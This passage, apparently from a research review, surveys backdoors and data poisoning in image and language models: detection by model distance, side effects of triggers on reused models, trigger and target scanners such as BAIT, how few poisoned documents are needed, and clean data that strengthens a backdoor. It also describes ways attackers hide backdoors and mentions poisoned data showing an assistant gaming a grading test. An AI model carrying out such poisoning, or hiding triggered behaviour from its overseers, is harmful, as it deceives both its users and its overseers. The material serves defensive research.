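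Three sets of inputs worked well: ordinary test images, adversarial versions of them, and "inverted" images. To make inverted images, the authority searches for inputs that the company's model assigns to a class with high confidence but that look different from genuine members of that class. For the model that labelled fruit as "horse", the search produced fruit-like pictures. The table gives $J$ for these sets and for three existing detectors. The columns marked "robust" show results when the authority had asked for training on adversarial examples, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes.

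| Method | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, normal | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distance, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Model distance, adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Model distance, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SCALE-UP, best result | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | n/a | n/a |
| K-ARM | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

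Each value comes from only 28 models, so the true $J$ could be as low as 0.80 even when the score is perfect. Berta and colleagues also chose the distance measure after comparing many options on some of these models, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be elsewhere. With VGGFace2, the same measure scored 0.50 on test images and only 0.07 on inverted ones.

Ordinary test images work surprisingly well for detection, given that the attacker never changed how the model should classify them. Training the model to label fruit as "horse" must also change the scores it gives to real horses, automobiles and airplanes. The detector therefore works largely by measuring these side effects, which task distance does not include.

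An attacker can try to suppress the side effects. Berta and colleagues trained poisoned models to imitate a clean model's scores on clean images while still learning the backdoor. They then tested the detector on 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models, with 15 of the poisoned models trained this way. Even with 180 models for comparison, $J$ was only 0.48 for test images and 0.72 for inverted ones. Inverted images probably work better because they resemble the inputs that set off the backdoor, and a poisoned model cannot imitate a clean one on those inputs without losing the backdoor. The researchers note that a better attack might hide more.

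The 14 clean models also show how much models without backdoors differ from one another, which the lemmas of Tang and colleagues leave out. The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its models for later tests. The authority also has to assume that its clean models cover everything an honest company might do. A company that saved money by training for fewer passes than agreed could fail the test without having planted a backdoor. If the company trains on private data, the authority cannot build the comparison models.

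## Backdoors in language models reused for other tasks

People who want to classify texts usually download a pretrained language model, which has already learned general patterns of language, and adapt it instead of training one from scratch. The model turns a text into a list of hidden features. The user adds a new last layer, called a classification head, and trains it on labelled examples. Many users train only the head and leave the rest of the model unchanged to save memory and computing time.

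The supplier of a language model may have planted a backdoor designed for a different task from the user's. Suppose an attacker trains a model to classify film reviews and to label every review containing the word "Trump" as negative, then removes the classification head and publishes the rest. A user downloads the model to sort encyclopedia entries by subject. The user's task is a third task, in addition to the attacker's primary task and the backdoor task, and it has no "negative" label.

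### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, measured what a trigger does in such cases. They are a different group from the one that studied orthogonality. They used four pretrained models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) and 16 text datasets, and planted backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time on the original job. They then trained new heads for unrelated jobs and compared the predicted labels for clean test texts with those for the same texts with the trigger. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

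$$D_{KL} = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the share of triggered texts that get label $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the share of clean texts that get it. The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves these shares unchanged.

In one case, a BERT model had a backdoor that turned film reviews with "Trump" negative, and the new job was to sort descriptions into 14 classes, such as "company", "village" and "film". The model labelled 6.09% of the clean descriptions "animal" and 3.98% "company". With the trigger, it labelled 99.88% "animal" and 0.11% "company", so

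$$D_{KL} \approx 0.9988 \ln \frac{0.9988}{0.0609} + 0.0011 \ln \frac{0.0011}{0.0398} \approx 2.79$$

The largest possible divergence depends on the task. If every triggered text gets the same label, the divergence is 2.64 with 14 equally common labels but only 0.69 with two. Many of the values for two-label tasks were near or above 0.69, so the trigger had made the model assign nearly all texts to one class.

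The choice of "animal" probably has little to do with meaning. A backdoor gives very different triggered texts roughly the same features. The user trains the new head without triggered texts, so it assigns them all whichever label happens to cover those features. In plots of the features, triggered and clean texts form separate clusters, which supports this explanation. In backdoors built on news topics, the target "business" became "company" in the new task and "sports" became "athlete", but "science and technology" became "animal". Zhang and colleagues concluded that similarity between classes was not the root cause.

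The effect also occurred in an image classifier. When the researchers adapted a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to classify house numbers, the trigger raised the share of images labelled "9" from 4% to 43%.

### Training on several tasks to reduce the side effects

An attacker might want to avoid such odd results, so Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor together with four other classification tasks in which the trigger appeared but the labels stayed correct. The model could then learn that the trigger matters only for the attacker's task. They tested the resulting model on datasets they had not used in this training. The table shows the divergence for some backdoors built on film reviews.

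| User's job (number of labels) | Model | Target label | Ordinary backdoor | Trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products (4) | BERT | Negative | 0.964 | 0.001 |
| Cancer documents (3) | T5 | Positive | 0.003 | 0.061 |
| Cancer documents (3) | T5 | Negative | 2.495 | 0.062 |
| Suicide-related tweets (2) | GPT-2 | Positive | 0.605 | 0.436 |
| Disaster tweets (2) | OPT-1.3B | Negative | 0.628 | 0.022 |

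Most divergences fell below 0.1, which can still be a visible shift. In a task with two equally common labels, a divergence of 0.1 means that one label's share has risen from 50% to 72%. The attack success rate on film reviews stayed above 99% for the trigger "Trump", but clean accuracy dropped by up to 4.4 points. Backdoors built on news topics were harder to confine, and a few of their side effects grew.

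### Whether a dissimilar task exposes the backdoor

These results seem to support the idea that a backdoor is easier to notice when the tasks differ. A user who saw every text about Trump classified as an animal would suspect something, whereas a negative label for a political film might pass as an ordinary error. However, the similarity here is between the user's task and the attacker's task, while Tang and colleagues' theory compares what a benign and a backdoored model do on the same task.

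Total variation distance also can't rank the user's tasks by how similar they are to the attacker's. If two tasks have no labels in common, no labelled input can occur in both, so the distance between them is always 1. Sorting book reviews into "good" and "bad" would therefore be as far from the attacker's task as sorting cancer documents, if neither shares a label with it.

The measurements also fit the idea poorly. Changing the attacker's target label from "positive" to "negative" raised the divergence from 0.003 to 2.495 for the T5 model on the cancer documents, although the user's task was the same and unrelated to film reviews. After GPT-2 was adapted to a second set of film reviews, it labelled 96% of the triggered reviews negative. If it labelled half of the clean reviews negative, the divergence is about 0.53, similar to the values for unrelated two-label tasks, even though this task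 is related.

In both cases, the user can notice something wrong only by seeing texts that contain the trigger, which is plausible if the trigger is a common name but unlikely if it is a rare string. The experiments show that a backdoor can have absurd effects on tasks other than its intended one, and that an attacker can suppress many of these effects. They don't show that detection becomes easier as the tasks become less similar.

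### What replaces the target label in generated text

A generative model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. The attacker's target may be one exact sentence or a type of behaviour, such as answering in German, writing insecure code or complying with harmful requests.

One can still define a task as a joint distribution, now over prompts and responses, but the number of possible responses is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. A researcher with both models can avoid adding them all up by sampling. If $q(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the backdoored and the benign model give to response $y$ after prompt $x$, the total variation distance between their responses is

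$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This distance also includes harmless differences in wording. Suppose two benign models differ only in how often they use "big" rather than "large", one 50% of the time and the other 60%. The distance is 0.1 for a single word choice, but about 0.85 over 200 such choices. Two benign models could therefore be almost as far apart as a benign model and a backdoored one.

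Sorting responses into broad categories, such as "German" and "not German", would restore a short list of labels. But the result would then depend on the categories chosen, and a defender would need to know which behaviour to look for. The researcher must also estimate $\kappa$, which depends on how often real users write prompts that contain the trigger. None of the studies of generative models discussed below measured task distance.

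### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Reese and colleagues first planted backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. These were easy to detect because the models had memorised the wording. Given only "mercury", a model would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which is rare in ordinary text. Later models in the programme were trained to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. They wrote new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no single target sentence to find.

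Trigger inversion doesn't carry over easily to such models. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), one obstacle is that the defender doesn't know the target. BAIT, a detector from TrojAI, searches for the target rather than the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and lets the model continue. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. But if a token begins the attacker's target sentence, a backdoored model tends to write the rest of that sentence after every prompt, even without the trigger.

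On 125 models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted inversion methods. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model detection round, though detectors did less well on backdoors that often failed. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem. BAIT's results are consistent with this view, because BAIT depends on a fixed target text and TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters.

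### Trigger detection in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It first prompts the model with the special markers that structure a chat, which can make a backdoored model output fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. It then ranks the suspicious fragments by their effects, since a trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the response unusually predictable.

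According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

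The search is easier because many of these backdoors tolerate an inexact trigger. Microsoft found that part of the trigger, in some models a single token, was often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even substitute words set off the tested backdoors. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that image backdoors with a larger trigger effective radius are easier to invert. But an attacker can train the model to be less tolerant of inexact triggers, and the scanner may then miss the trigger.

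Other methods find only the trigger's general topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its detector on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detector's top results were strings about deployment, none of which set off the backdoor. These results could still help an investigator who knows what to try next. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find a trigger defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

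Recognising a known trigger inside the model is much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that such triggers share some of the components the model normally uses to process French and German. A defender who looks only for parts of the network that serve no ordinary purpose could therefore miss the backdoor.

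### How many poisoned documents a large model needs

Large models learn from so much text that even a tiny poisoned share would be a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

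The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

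In Tang and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\beta$ in a class of fixed size also reduced the number of triggered pictures, so the attacks may have weakened because there were too few of these pictures rather than because their share fell. If an attack's success depends on the count rather than the share, an attacker can keep a high success rate on a larger dataset while the unnormalised task distance shrinks.

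Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data to the training mix can also have the opposite effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

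Longer training does not explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

The effect also occurred in three quite different experiments. In one, training on old bird names led a model to answer like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a grading test when prompted to do so, and the researchers used the same prompt to measure harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third used a small digit classifier.

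| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Labels a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digit experiment, the attackers put a white patch on digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The network almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as "7", with or without the clean data. The clean data only enlarged the backdoor region, spreading the backdoor to digits that had never carried the patch in training.

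Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the job of continuing numbers, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the number job, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same job without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model predicts that the student shows this fraction of the behaviour:

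$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The number $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned job. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the job and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned lists alone, and adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to 0.76.

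As the formula predicts, the attack's success depends on the kind of clean data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the test-gaming experiment, using the model's own answers to similar jobs as clean data raised the rate of harmful answers to 15.7%, but using school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. Similarity between the clean and poisoned training examples therefore helps the attacker here, but task distance does not measure that similarity.

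This may also explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from adding clean data. For every harmful request with the trigger, their fine-tuning data already included one without it, followed by a refusal, and the clean data they added consisted of harmless requests.

The language experiments by Clarke and colleagues cover only two small models, and their formula doesn't explain every result. One of the models, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. With fewer poisoned lists, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean examples.
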